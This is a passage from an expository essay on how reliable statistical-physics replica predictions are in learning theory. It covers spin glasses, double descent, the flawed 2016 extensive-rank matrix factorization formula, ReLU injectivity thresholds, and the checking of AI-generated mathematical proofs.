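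Selection begins earlier, when researchers choose their models. In *Statistical physics of inference*, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015) say they work in the Bayesian teacher-student setting because the link with physics is clearest there, and that they don't consider the Bayesian approach more correct than others. This choice is sensible for a review, but it means much of the evidence comes from models in which the method was likely to work. Someone who trains a deep network by gradient descent, by contrast, has a non-convex loss and doesn't know the distribution that produced the data.

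The table's five cases are also too few to establish a low failure rate. Suppose that each prediction of a certain kind has the same probability p of being wrong, independently of the others. Five successes in a row then have probability (1 − p)^5, which stays above 5% as long as p is below 45%. The table alone therefore cannot exclude a failure rate of 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. Twenty successes in twenty predictions would still be consistent with a failure rate of 14%, and even that figure would apply only to predictions similar to those twenty.

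The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is the best reply to this objection. It is neither convex nor Bayes-optimal, and its solution breaks replica symmetry in the most complicated way known, yet the formula is right. The Ising perceptron would be a second such success if Shmalo's computer-assisted proof holds up. These two cases deserve more weight than several more convex ones would. But by the same calculation, two successes in two cases are consistent with a failure rate of up to 78%, so most of the confidence has to come from other evidence, such as agreement with simulations.

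How often physicists were right also depends on which version of a prediction one counts. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's 1975 solution of their own model was wrong, and so was the capacity of 4/π for the Ising perceptron. If the first published answer counts, both models move from the successes to the failures. Physicists leave these answers out because other physicists soon corrected them, which is fair only if such corrections are reliable. At least one later published formula, for matrix factorization, also turned out to be wrong, as the next section discusses.

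Physicists have no agreed answer to some questions for a proof to confirm. In the Edwards-Anderson model, the spins sit on a lattice and interact only with their neighbors, which is closer to a real magnet. Chatterjee writes that there are several competing pictures of the model's low-temperature behavior and that many basic questions about it remain open. Physicists have argued for decades over these pictures, which contradict one another, so at least some of the experts are wrong.

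### Negative entropy and other impossible answers

The 1975 solution of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is also the best example for the second claim. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick assumed replica symmetry. Without an outside field, the overlap q then satisfies

q = E tanh²(β√q z),

where z is again a standard Gaussian variable. Their free energy then gives an entropy per spin of

S = s(β) − β²(1 − q)²/4.

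The term s(β) is the average entropy of a single spin in a random field of strength √q z. It is positive and vanishes as the temperature goes to zero, because each spin then aligns with its field. In the same limit, 1 − q shrinks in proportion to the temperature and β(1 − q) approaches √(2/π), so the entropy approaches −1/(2π), or about −0.159 per spin.

A negative entropy is impossible here, as in the Ising perceptron, because the entropy at zero temperature is essentially the logarithm of a whole number, in this case the number of lowest-energy arrangements. For 1,000 spins, an entropy of −0.159 per spin would mean about 10^(−69) arrangements. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick reported the problem in their own paper.

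In 1978 de Almeida and Thouless located the error by testing what happens if the overlaps between replicas deviate slightly from the common value q. A valid saddle point has to be stable against such deviations, but the saddle point with equal overlaps is unstable below a certain temperature. This test detects the error even at temperatures where the entropy is still positive. A year later Parisi proposed a solution that divides the replicas into nested blocks. One level of blocks raises the zero-temperature entropy from −0.16 to about −0.01, and infinitely many levels raise it to zero. Physicists adopted the new formula before anyone had proved any part of it.

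The second claim holds in this case, because the correction took about four years and the proof took another 27. But the symptom was unusually easy to see. The replica-symmetric solution also gives a lowest energy of −√(2/π), or about −0.798 per spin, while Parisi's formula gives −0.763. An energy that is off by less than 5% is not obviously wrong. If this had been the only sign of trouble, physicists would have needed good simulations to notice it, and spin glasses are hard to simulate because the system gets stuck in local minima.

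The stability test is more useful because it can detect a wrong solution even when that solution doesn't produce an impossible number. But it covers only small deviations from the assumed solution, so a saddle point can pass even when a very different solution is the correct one. Physicists know this and compare the candidates they can think of, but no general procedure guarantees that they have thought of all of them.

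The phrase "without needing proofs" is also too strong. The negative entropy exposed an error only because everyone accepted a very short theorem, that a discrete system has an entropy of at least zero. The capacity of 4/π violated another short theorem, the counting bound of 1. These cases show that physicists can do without a full proof of the final formula, but in both they found the error by comparing a heuristic result with something they could prove in a few lines.

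### Double descent before machine learning took it up

Supporters of the third claim often mention double descent. As a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak where the model has just enough weights to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. The ridge-regression formula in the first section has such a peak at α = 1 when the penalty is small. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named the curve in 2019 and found it in several kinds of model, including neural networks. Many machine-learning researchers were surprised, because textbooks taught that a model large enough to fit noisy data exactly would predict badly.

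Physicists had seen the double-descent peak in test error about thirty years before Belkin and colleagues described it. Marco Loog and colleagues collected the evidence in a 2020 letter, *A brief prehistory of double descent*, which goes back to a 1989 paper by Vallet, Cailton and Refregier. Manfred Opper and colleagues calculated a similar curve for a perceptron in 1990. In 1992 Anders Krogh and John Hertz analyzed a linear student with noisy labels and found that a penalty on large weights removes the peak. The physicists kept the number of weights fixed and varied the number of examples, while Belkin and colleagues mainly varied the size of the model. In both cases, the peak occurs where the number of weights is about equal to the number of examples.

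The thirty-year gap is real, but a missing proof cannot explain it. For ordinary least squares with independent Gaussian inputs and noise of variance σ², the average excess error of the student is exactly

σ²d / (n − d − 1)

whenever n is greater than d + 1. This follows from the average of the inverse of a random covariance matrix, which is standard material in multivariate statistics. For 800 weights, 880 examples and σ² = 0.1, it gives 1.01, close to the 1.0 that the formula for the high-dimensional limit gives at α = 1.1. The expression grows without limit as n comes down toward d, so it already contains one side of the peak. Machine-learning researchers could have had a proof of the effect at any time since 1990, if they had looked for one.

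Ordinary explanations seem more likely. The early papers appeared in physics journals that few machine-learning researchers read, and for a long time most practitioners avoided models with as many weights as examples. The subject became popular when experiments showed the same curve in models people were using.

Double descent is weak evidence either way on whether rigor matters. A theorem published in 1990 might have drawn attention outside physics and shortened the delay, but a textbook formula that implied the peak did not make it famous.

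The table better supports the third claim. Someone who accepted only proved results would have waited 12 to 30 years for these five formulas, with a median of 26. Physicists used them in the meantime. Gabrié and colleagues write that the work of the 1980s and 1990s produced results on storage and generalization that were out of reach for rigorous techniques. For example, the learning curve of the committee machine was available from 1992 to anyone willing to trust the replica method. Waiting for a proof delays the use of a correct formula but avoids reliance on a wrong one, and in 1992 nobody could be sure whether this formula was correct.

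### What a proof costs when an AI system writes it

These proofs took considerable work, but not all of that effort would otherwise have gone into physics. Chatterjee notes that Talagrand came to spin glasses after foundational work in probability and analysis. Without spin glasses, he would probably have proved more theorems in other parts of mathematics rather than done more replica calculations. Groups that do both kinds of work do have less time for new predictions when they work on proofs, but the same project can produce both. The 2018 paper on the committee machine contains a proof of the old formula, a new version of AMP and evidence that fast algorithms fail in some cases where learning is possible in principle.

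The fourth claim is strongest where no formula exists yet. In her 2021 slides, Zdeborová considered a two-layer network in which the numbers of inputs, hidden units, outputs and examples all grow in proportion. She listed "no known (even heuristic) formula" for the best possible error of such a network. Mathematicians have nothing to prove there until someone predicts a formula, so an extra month of heuristic work may well be worth more than an extra month of proving.

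Proofs have also started to become easier to produce. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to Quartz, all ten solutions came with complete proofs in Lean, the proof assistant described in the previous section. Lean users can mark a missing step with the word "sorry", which did not appear in the published files.

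A much larger release followed on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, with statistical physics among the subjects. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of computing on average, at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service. Comparing those three hours with the 27 years between Parisi's formula and Talagrand's proof overstates the model's ability, because it leaves out the problems the model didn't solve. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about one in eleven, and these may be the ones that suited it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician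 at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems as well. Without them, outsiders cannot judge which kinds of problem the model can solve.

Only part of the release has been checked by machine. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 manuscripts with Lean verification out of 722, or 22%. Infobae reports about 42%, but for the main results. The two numbers are probably compatible, because 42% of 372 families is about 156. Either way, a person has to check the arguments for more than half of the main results.

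Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported three withdrawals within 24 hours of the release. A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the two others used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting claims or clarifying hypotheses. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

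Nobody has checked all 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals don't show that the error rate is very low. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Human checking is slow. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. He expects the community to take a long time to accept the results.

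The manuscripts are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favorite problems. Others were enthusiastic, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who spoke of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

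The manuscripts with Lean proofs matter most to the argument about how much work proofs take. If a system can produce a formal proof of a replica formula in a few hours, physicists no longer have to give up months of other work for one. They still need a specialist to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, with the right order of limits and no extra hypothesis. A proof that nobody can follow would add little understanding, but confirmation alone may be worth a few hours. An AI-written proof without a formal version moves the work from the author to the reader, who has to search a long and possibly unreadable text for a wrong sign.

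## Published predictions that rested on hidden assumptions

The replica method does not always agree with exact solutions, although a common defense of it is that it has done so wherever the two could be compared. The five confirmed formulas in the previous section do agree, but in 2016 a group of experts in the method published a formula that disagrees with an exact solution of the same model, even though they had derived it in two different ways. In other cases, physicists noticed the replica method failing, or it was right where a rival heuristic was wrong.

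### Factorizing a matrix of high rank

Many data sets form a large matrix Y that is roughly the product of two unknown matrices, F and X. In dictionary learning, each column of Y is one observation, such as a small patch of an image. The columns of F are basic patterns, and X contains the amount of each pattern in each observation. The task is to recover F and X from Y, a noisy version of their product.

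Let F be an m × r matrix and X an r × p matrix, where r is the rank. When r stays fixed while m and p grow, researchers know the lowest possible error in detail. The problem is much harder when r grows in proportion to m and p, a regime physicists call extensive rank.

Kabashima, Krzakala and colleagues proposed a solution for extensive rank in *Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization* (2016), first posted as a preprint in 2014. Their solution for the Bayes-optimal setting consists of three coupled equations for three numbers, which determine the lowest possible error for F and for X. They applied it to dictionary learning, matrix completion, factor analysis and several other problems.

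The paper has a section on why its results are not rigorous and why the authors still conjecture that they are exact. They gave several reasons:

- The replica method and the cavity method led to the same equations, which they called an important cross-check.
- They knew of only one way in which the cavity assumptions could fail, replica symmetry breaking, and it cannot occur in the Bayes-optimal setting.
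- They expected the near-independence that the cavity method assumes to hold, because the network of interactions resembled that of compressed sensing, a related problem in which mathematicians had already proved the corresponding results.
- Mathematicians had later confirmed many earlier predictions of this kind.

Kabashima and colleagues expected a proof to follow the same path as their cavity calculation.

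Their formula also passed a simple test of the kind that showed the 4/π capacity for the Ising perceptron was wrong. Y contains mp numbers. If a fraction ρ of the entries of X are nonzero, F and X together contain about mr + ρrp unknown numbers, so recovery without noise requires mp to be at least that large. With m = r and ρ = 0.2, this means at least 1.25r observations. Wherever the formula predicted a continuous transition to perfect recovery, the transition lay exactly at this bound.

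The formula is nevertheless wrong. *Perturbative construction of mean-field equations in extensive-rank matrix factorization and denoising* (Maillard, Krzakala and colleagues, 2022) reports that the formula neglects correlations that remain in large systems. Three of the paper's four authors had also written the 2016 paper, and they say they had known about the flaws since 2017.

### An assumption about too many variables at once

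The error comes from a step that looks harmless. Each entry of the product is

Z_μl = (1/√r) Σ_i F_μi X_il,

a sum of r independent terms. By the central limit theorem, a single entry is nearly Gaussian when r is large, and so is any fixed number of entries taken together. Kabashima and colleagues treated all the entries as jointly Gaussian. But there are mp of them, a number that grows like r², and the ordinary central limit theorem does not cover so many variables at once.

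Maillard and colleagues show with a short calculation that the assumption is false. They multiply the four entries of Z where two rows and two columns cross. In the simple case where F and X have standard Gaussian entries, any two different entries of Z are uncorrelated. If they were also jointly Gaussian, they would be independent, and the product would average zero.

The true average is 1/r. Multiplying out the four sums gives terms with four indices, and a term has a nonzero average only if all four indices are equal. There are r such terms, and the four factors of 1/√r contribute 1/r².

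For r = 1,000 the average product is only 0.001, too small to notice in a single rectangle of entries. But the matrix contains on the order of m²p² rectangles, and the sum of the products over all of them, divided by r³, tends to (m/r)²(p/r)². For m = p = r this limit is 1, whereas the Gaussian assumption gives 0.

The perceptron calculations in the first section don't have this problem, because the few inner products they use for each example are exactly jointly Gaussian.

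### An expansion whose third term does not vanish

A false assumption can still lead to a correct formula if the neglected part has no effect on the result. Maillard and colleagues therefore calculated the free energy by a method that shows the neglected terms one by one, the Plefka-Georges-Yedidia expansion. They mostly treat a symmetric version of the problem, in which the student observes a noisy version of XXᵀ/√r for a single unknown m × r matrix X. The calculation has four steps:

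1. Introduce an auxiliary variable H_μν for each observed entry. All the coupling between variables is then in products of the form H_μν X_μi X_νi.
2. Fix the mean and variance of every variable.
3. Multiply the coupling by a number η. At η = 0 the variables are independent, and the free energy is easy to compute.
4. Expand the free energy in powers of η, set η = 1, and look for the means and variances that make the result stationary.

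Stopping after η² gives exactly the equations that Kabashima and colleagues' message-passing algorithm satisfies once it stops changing. The next term is

(η³ / 6r^(3/2)) Σ_i Σ g_μν g_νρ g_ρμ v_μi v_νi v_ρi,

where the inner sum runs over all triples of different rows μ, ν and ρ. The number v_μi is the student's remaining uncertainty about X_μi. With Gaussian noise, g_μν is the observed entry minus its estimate, divided by the noise variance.

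The third-order term sums the products of residuals around triangles of three rows. If the residuals were independent, positive and negative products would cancel, and the term would be negligible compared with the others. But the observed matrix contains XXᵀ/√r, whose entries have an average product of 1/√r around each triangle when the entries of X have unit variance. There are on the order of m³ triangles, enough to offset this small average. Maillard and colleagues find that the third-order term is generally as large as the terms the 2016 formula keeps and scales as α^(3/2), where α = m/r.

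When F and X are different matrices, the first neglected term is of fourth order. This is because each observed entry connects a row of F to a column of X, so triangles cannot form and the shortest closed loop has four edges.

The expansion is itself heuristic. To estimate the size of the third-order term, Maillard and colleagues assume that the residuals behave like a certain kind of random matrix. They also conjecture that all the orders together give the exact solution. They therefore compared the expansion with the exact solution in a case that has one.

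### The Gaussian case as a check

The exact solution is for a simpler task, denoising, in which the student only has to estimate the product XXᵀ, not X itself. Both tasks have the same posterior distribution and partition function, so a formula that gives the wrong free energy for one is also wrong for the other.

If X and the noise are Gaussian, the free energy reduces to the Harish-Chandra-Itzykson-Zuber integral, an average over all rotations of a matrix. The physicist Andrei Matytsin derived its limit for large matrices in 1994, and Alice Guionnet and Ofer Zeitouni proved it in 2002. The best possible estimate keeps the eigenvectors of the observed matrix and adjusts its eigenvalues.

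Let Δ be the noise variance and y an eigenvalue of the observed matrix, scaled by 1/√m and shifted so that the eigenvalues average zero. The second-order theory replaces every y by y/(1 + Δ). This would be the best choice if the entries of XXᵀ were independent, and it gives an error of Δ/(1 + Δ). For small α, the exact solution replaces y by

y/(1 + Δ) − √α · Δ/(1 + Δ)² · [1 − y²/(1 + Δ)],

up to smaller corrections. With Δ = 1 and α = 0.04, an eigenvalue of 2 becomes 1.05 instead of 1, and an eigenvalue of −2 becomes −0.95 instead of −1. The asymmetry makes sense because XXᵀ has a few large positive eigenvalues and no equally large negative ones, so a large positive value is more likely to be signal. The third-order term of the expansion gives exactly this correction, which is good evidence that the expansion identifies what the 2016 formula lacks.

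The old formula's inaccuracy depends strongly on α. For Δ = 1 it predicts an error of 0.5 at every α, while the exact formula gives about 0.44 at α = 1 and 0.494 at α = 0.1, where the two differ by little more than 1%. Someone who tested the old formula only at small α could easily have concluded that it was right. Maillard and colleagues ran the optimal eigenvalue correction on random matrices with 3,000 rows, and its error matched the exact value at every setting they tried. A similar simulation on the simpler task would have exposed the mistake at larger α.

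Christian Schmidt had already found the discrepancy in his 2018 doctoral thesis by applying the 2016 approximation to Gaussian denoising. He also tried to add the missing correlations to the replica calculation, but his corrected version was not exact either. Jean Barbier and Nicolas Macris extended his attempt in 2021. Their replica calculation describes the system by a distribution of eigenvalues instead of a few overlaps, and they conjecture that the result is exact for Gaussian noise. Researchers have since used such methods in the theory of wide neural networks.

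Stopping at third order does not solve the problem. For α = 5 and weak noise, the third-order estimate can be worse than the second-order one. In part of that range, its free energy violates a simple bound that every true free energy satisfies. Maillard and colleagues also tried iterating the third-order equations as a factorization algorithm, but the iterations either diverged or converged to the trivial answer of zero.

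### Why the second derivation did not help

Checking the replica and cavity methods against each other did not expose the error because both calculations neglected the same correlations. The replica calculation assumed joint Gaussianity, and the cavity calculation assumed that the messages were nearly independent. Maillard and colleagues show that the cavity assumption is equivalent to dropping the higher terms of the expansion. Agreement between the two methods was good evidence against an algebra mistake, but it could not test an assumption they shared.

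The error was already present for whole numbers of replicas, where the calculation averaged Z^n over an incorrect joint distribution. The steps that usually attract suspicion did not cause it. Replica symmetry holds here, and neither the exchange of limits nor the continuation to n = 0 introduced the error. The model is Bayes-optimal and so belongs to the class in which most confirmed predictions lie, but predictions for models in that class can still be wrong.

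The error in the 2016 paper was an invalid approximation within a replica calculation, so a defender can fairly say that the replica method itself did not fail. That defense weakens the original claim, which then covers only calculations without mistakes, and a reader of the paper had no way of knowing that this calculation contained one. Other groups relied on essentially the same approximation, including two that published work on multi-layer versions of the problem in 2021. Kabashima and colleagues had clearly labeled their results as conjectures, which is what Jaffe and Quinn asked for, but others still built on the error.

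An exact special case exposed the mistake, using a theorem Guionnet and Zeitouni had proved for other reasons. An attempt to prove the 2016 formula would probably have exposed it too, by failing at the Gaussian assumption, since a proof has to justify the joint distribution of all the entries. The researchers expected a proof along the lines of their cavity argument, but no such proof can exist.

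### When a ReLU layer loses information

In matrix factorization, two heuristics gave the same wrong answer. A theorem ruled out one of two conflicting heuristic answers to a question about neural networks.

A ReLU layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and replaces every negative result with zero. The layer is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Suppose x has d coordinates and W has m rows of independent Gaussian entries. Each positive output gives one linear equation for x, while each zero gives only an inequality. Recovering d unknowns takes d equations, so the layer is injective if every nonzero input has at least d positive outputs. The question is how large α = m/d must be for the layer to be injective.

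A typical input has about m/2 positive outputs, so α = 2 would be enough for typical inputs, but the layer also has to work for the worst input. Finding the input with the fewest positive outputs is a version of the spherical perceptron problem, with inputs in the role of weights. Since the capacity of that perceptron is 2, some input makes nearly any chosen 2d outputs negative at once. This leaves at most about m − 2d positive outputs, which is too few if α is below 3. Researchers had used slightly better arguments to prove that, with probability approaching one as d grows, the layer is not injective for α up to 3.3 and is injective for α from 9.091 upward.

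The first prediction for the exact threshold came from geometry. The outputs before the ReLU form a random d-dimensional subspace of m-dimensional space. The layer is not injective if this subspace contains a nonzero vector with fewer than d positive coordinates. Exact formulas exist for the average of quantities that add up over the pieces of a shape, but the probability that the subspace contains such a vector is not a quantity of this kind. Daniel Paleka, Charles Clum and coauthors therefore replaced it with the average Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of the intersection between the subspace and the set of vectors with fewer than d positive coordinates. For convex cones, the Euler characteristic shows whether there is an intersection. This set isn't convex, so the replacement is a heuristic. It gives a threshold of about 8.34.

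Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, used the replica method instead. Assuming replica symmetry gives a threshold of 7.65 outputs per input coordinate, but that assumption fails in this problem, and a Parisi-style calculation gives about 6.698. For an input with 1,000 coordinates, the layer would therefore need roughly 6,700 outputs by this heuristic and 8,340 by the earlier one. Afonso Bandeira had worked on both predictions, and the new study was done partly to check the older one.

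Maillard and colleagues settled part of the disagreement by proving that the layer is injective with probability approaching one whenever α exceeds 7.65, which rules out 8.34. Their main proof uses an inequality by Yehoram Gordon that compares a problem about a random matrix with a simpler one about random vectors. A second proof, from Gordon's "escape through a mesh" theorem, reaches 7.65 quickly.

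The theorem states that a random subspace misses a set of unit vectors with high probability if the width of the set is clearly below √(m − d). The width is the average, over random Gaussian vectors h, of the largest inner product between h and a vector in the set. Here the set contains the unit vectors with fewer than d positive coordinates. Up to scaling, the one that best matches h has the same negative coordinates as h and keeps only the largest positive ones, about d of them.

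Let t be the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability 1/α, and let φ be its density. The squared width is then about m·(1/2 + 1/α + tφ(t)), and the condition for injectivity becomes

2/α + tφ(t) < 1/2.

At α = 7.65, t is about 1.12 and the left side is 0.261 + 0.239 = 0.500. At α = 8.34, the left side is about 0.475, so the layer is already injective.

The theorem also shows why the Euler characteristic was misleading. Between 7.65 and 8.34, the set of inputs with too few positive outputs is almost always empty, and an empty set has an Euler characteristic of zero. The average Euler characteristic is still exponentially large, so rare weight matrices must dominate the average, as rare runs do in the coin example of the first section.

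The bound does not prove the replica prediction of 6.698. Rigorous results place the threshold between 3.3 and 7.65, an interval that also contains many wrong values. The prediction depends on the conjectures that Parisi's formula gives the correct free energy for this perceptron and that the free energy at very low temperature determines how few positive outputs the worst input has. The replica method is favored here because a theorem refuted its rival, which is weaker support than a proof that the threshold is 6.698.

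Using simulation to determine which of the two values was correct would have been difficult, because it would have required finding the worst input among all directions in a high-dimensional space, which is a non-convex optimization problem. If a search found no bad input, one could still exist.

### A partition function with infinite moments

The replica method can also fail before it yields a final formula. Urbanczik describes such a case in *Statistical physics of independent component analysis* (2003). Independent component analysis is a method for separating a mixture of signals into its sources, such as the voices of several people talking in one room. It relies on mixtures looking more Gaussian than individual sources.

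In Urbanczik's model, each example ξ has d components and contains one non-Gaussian source in an unknown direction. The student looks for the unit vector J that maximizes the average of (J·ξ)³ over P examples, so the partition function Z contains the exponential of a cube. The Gaussian density of J·ξ decreases only like the exponential of a negative square, so the average of Z over training sets and its higher moments are infinite. The replica method therefore has no finite moments to continue to n = 0.

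One can try to repair the calculation by cutting the cube off above some value K³, letting K grow with d, and hoping that the choice of K doesn't matter. But the replica result depends on K. It predicts a sudden jump from learning nothing to finding the source perfectly at

P = K·d / s,

where s is the average cube of the source. Urbanczik's simulations use a source with s of about 2.83. With d = 100, a cutoff of √d puts the jump at about 350 examples, a cutoff of d puts it at 3,500, and a cutoff of e^d puts it at about 10^45. Urbanczik calls the last kind of prediction ridiculous.

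The right cutoff is √d. The inner product of a unit vector with an example cannot exceed the example's length, which is about √d, so this cutoff removes almost nothing. With this cutoff, the replica curve agreed well with simulations that ran an algorithm from many random starting vectors and kept the best result.

A simple argument gives the same number. If J points at one example, that example alone contributes about d^(3/2)/P to the average, while the true source direction contributes s. The true direction contributes more once P exceeds d^(3/2)/s, which is about 350 for d = 100. Below that number, the student does best by memorizing a single example.

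Urbanczik then used the cavity method to find the correct scale without choosing a cutoff by hand. The usual form of the method also fails, because it again applies a Gaussian approximation outside its valid range, treating J·ξ as Gaussian even near √d, where the distribution has to end. Urbanczik corrected this and obtained a result that differs from the replica formula. If r is now the overlap between J and the source direction, and α = P/d^(3/2), memorizing one example contributes (1 − r²)^(3/2)/α in the cavity result but (1 − r²)/α in the replica result. For r² = 0.5 these are 0.35/α and 0.5/α. The two formulas agree at r = 0 and r = 1, so the predicted jump is the same.

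Nobody had to withdraw a published formula in this case. Urbanczik saw from the infinite moments and the arbitrary cutoff that something was wrong, and simulations supported the corrected scale. The example still contradicts the claim of universal agreement, because the replica recipe gives a definite answer for every cutoff and nearly all of these answers are wrong.

### An algorithm that missed part of the data

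Heuristics can also correct other researchers' expectations, as happened with principal component analysis (PCA). In the simplest model, the data are

Y = (λ/d) x xᵀ + W,

where x is a hidden vector, λ is the strength of the signal and W is symmetric noise. If the entries of W are independent Gaussian variables, a suitable form of AMP is known to reach the best possible error in many cases. In 2022 Jean Barbier, Francesco Camilli, Marco Mondelli and Manuel Sáenz studied noise with correlated entries, which they called structured PCA. Its probability density is proportional to exp(−(d/2) Tr V(W)), where V is a polynomial. A quadratic V gives back independent noise.

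A version of AMP for such noise already existed, with a proved state evolution, and it was the natural candidate for the optimal algorithm. The replica calculation predicted a lower error than this algorithm achieves, except for special distributions of x. The posterior distribution explains the gap, because it depends on x through Tr V(Y − (λ/d) x xᵀ). If V is quadratic, the data enter only through xᵀYx. If V also has a fourth-degree term, the data also enter through xᵀY²x and xᵀY³x. The older algorithm used only Y in each round, so it left out information available to the student.

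Barbier and coauthors designed a new AMP algorithm that includes the higher powers of Y. They proved its state evolution, and its error matches the replica prediction. The new algorithm outperforms the older one, which shows without relying on replicas that the older one was not optimal. The claim that no algorithm can outperform the new one still depends on replicas. The hidden assumption was that a method that is optimal for independent noise stays optimal for correlated noise once its correction terms are adapted.

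### The critique of 1985 and the replies

The claim that the replica method agrees with every exact solution was already in doubt in 1985, when Jacobus Verbaarschot and Martin Zirnbauer published *Critique of the replica trick*. They tested the method on the eigenvalues of large random Hermitian matrices with Gaussian entries, a standard model for the energy levels of complicated quantum systems. Physicists had known the exact answer since the 1960s. If s is the distance between two eigenvalues, measured in units of the average spacing, the density of pairs at that distance is

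1 − (sin πs / πs)² = 1 − 1/(2π²s²) + cos(2πs)/(2π²s²),

relative to what independent eigenvalues would give. The density is zero at s = 0 because the eigenvalues repel each other.

A standard expansion for large s finds the smooth term, 1/(2π²s²), but misses the oscillating one. The difference is considerable at short distances. At s = 1/2, the full formula gives 0.59, compared with 0.80 without the oscillating term. Verbaarschot and Zirnbauer found that the replica method did not reproduce the full formula, but the supersymmetry method, which needs no continuation to n = 0, did. They concluded that the replica method was reliable only where such expansions are.

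Much later, in 1999, Alex Kamenev and Marc Mézard replied by recovering the oscillating term for large s. They did this by adding saddle points that break replica symmetry, which earlier calculations had left out. Zirnbauer's *Another critique of the replica trick* questioned that same year how far their procedure could be trusted. Eugene Kanzieper in 2002, and Kim Splittorff and Verbaarschot in 2003, then used replicas to obtain exact results at all distances. They carried exact differential equations for the moments to n = 0, rather than continuing an approximation from whole numbers n.

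These replies show that the replica method can give the correct answer for this model, so the 1985 result does not prove that the method has a permanent defect. But the researchers who repaired the calculation already knew the correct answer. Someone applying the usual recipe to a model without an exact solution would have obtained a smooth curve, with nothing in it to suggest looking for further saddle points.

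## Boundary cases, where a correct formula stops being correct

The 2016 formula for matrix factorization was wrong for the model it was meant to describe. A formula can also be correct in the limit for which it was derived but inaccurate for a particular data set, if that data set is too small, too close to a critical ratio or too unlike the assumed distribution. A theorem includes explicit hypotheses, and some theorems also bound the error at finite size, so a reader can tell roughly where the formula holds. Heuristic derivations usually don't specify this range. Physicists also see the need to do so. Huang and Deng describe the physicist's mindset as looking for solvable limits with "explicit validity regimes".

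### Least squares with barely enough examples

Ordinary least squares is simple enough to compare a limit formula with the exact answer. Suppose each input consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, there are n examples, and the label noise has variance v. The excess error is the part of the test error that comes from the student's mistakes, not from noise in the test labels. In the high-dimensional limit it is

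v·d/(n − d).

Its exact mean over training sets, familiar from the discussion of double descent, is

v·d/(n − d − 1)

for every n above d + 1. With d = 100 the two compare as follows.

| Examples n | Limit formula | Exact mean |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00v | 1.01v |
| 110 | 10v | 11.1v |
| 102 | 50v | 100v |
| 101 | 100v | infinite |

The limit formula falls short of the exact mean by a fraction 1/(n − d), which depends only on the surplus of examples over inputs. Increasing d therefore doesn't reduce the relative error if the surplus stays the same. With d = 10,000 and n = 10,002, the limit formula gives 5,000v and the exact mean is 10,000v. The theorem behind the limit formula still holds, because it fixes α = n/d at a value above 1 as d grows, so the surplus grows too. At α = 1.02, the surplus is 2 for d = 100 but 200 for d = 10,000, where the formula is off by only 0.5%.

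The extra −1 comes from rare training sets. For given inputs, the excess error is v times the sum of the diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the n × d matrix of inputs. Each entry is distributed as 1/χ², where χ² is a sum of n − d + 1 squared standard Gaussian variables, and has mean 1/(n − d − 1). At n = 102 the sum of squares has only three terms, so it is sometimes very close to zero, and the training sets where this happens greatly raise the mean. For n up to 103, they also make the variance of the excess error infinite.

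### Error bounds for data sets of finite size

Many theorems in this subject state only that a quantity converges as d grows, without giving a rate. Such a theorem rules out a derivation error but doesn't show how accurate the formula is at d = 100.

The Curie-Weiss magnet from the first section has an explicit bound, which Loureiro sets as part of an exercise. For every d, (1/d) log Z is at most log(d + 1)/d above its limit and at most log(d(d + 1))/d below it. With d = 1,000 spins, these margins are 0.007 and 0.014 at any temperature and any external field.

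The average spin m converges more slowly than the free energy. At β = 1 without a field, its limit is 0, but its typical size shrinks only like d^(−1/4) and is still about 0.16 for 1,000 spins. A tight bound on the free energy therefore doesn't give an equally tight bound on quantities that physicists obtain by differentiating it, such as the test error.

Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, prove finite-size bounds for an actual learning problem. They ask whether a statistician with n = 1,000 examples and d = 50 inputs should treat d as fixed, as in classical statistics, as proportional to n, or as something in between. For unpenalized least squares with noise variance v, classical theory gives an excess error of vd/n = 0.0500v and the proportional limit gives 0.0526v. The exact mean is 0.0527v, so the proportional limit is more accurate here, even though d is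 only a twentieth of n.

Their theorem removes the need to choose. It splits the excess error into a variance, caused by label noise, and a bias, caused by the penalty λ and by directions that the data don't cover. The formula for the variance is

v·T/(n − T), with T = Tr[Σ²(Σ + λ*)⁻²],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The effective penalty λ* solves n(1 − λ/λ*) = Tr[Σ(Σ + λ*)⁻¹]. If Σ is the identity, n exceeds d and λ goes to zero, T becomes d and the formula reduces to vd/(n − d).

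Cheng and Montanari prove that, with high probability, the true variance is within a factor 1 ± Δ of this value, and they bound Δ. Earlier sharp results allowed an additive error, which can be larger than the excess error when the excess error is small. When the eigenvalues of Σ decay as a power law and λ is moderate, Δ shrinks roughly as 1/n for the variance and 1/√n for the bias.

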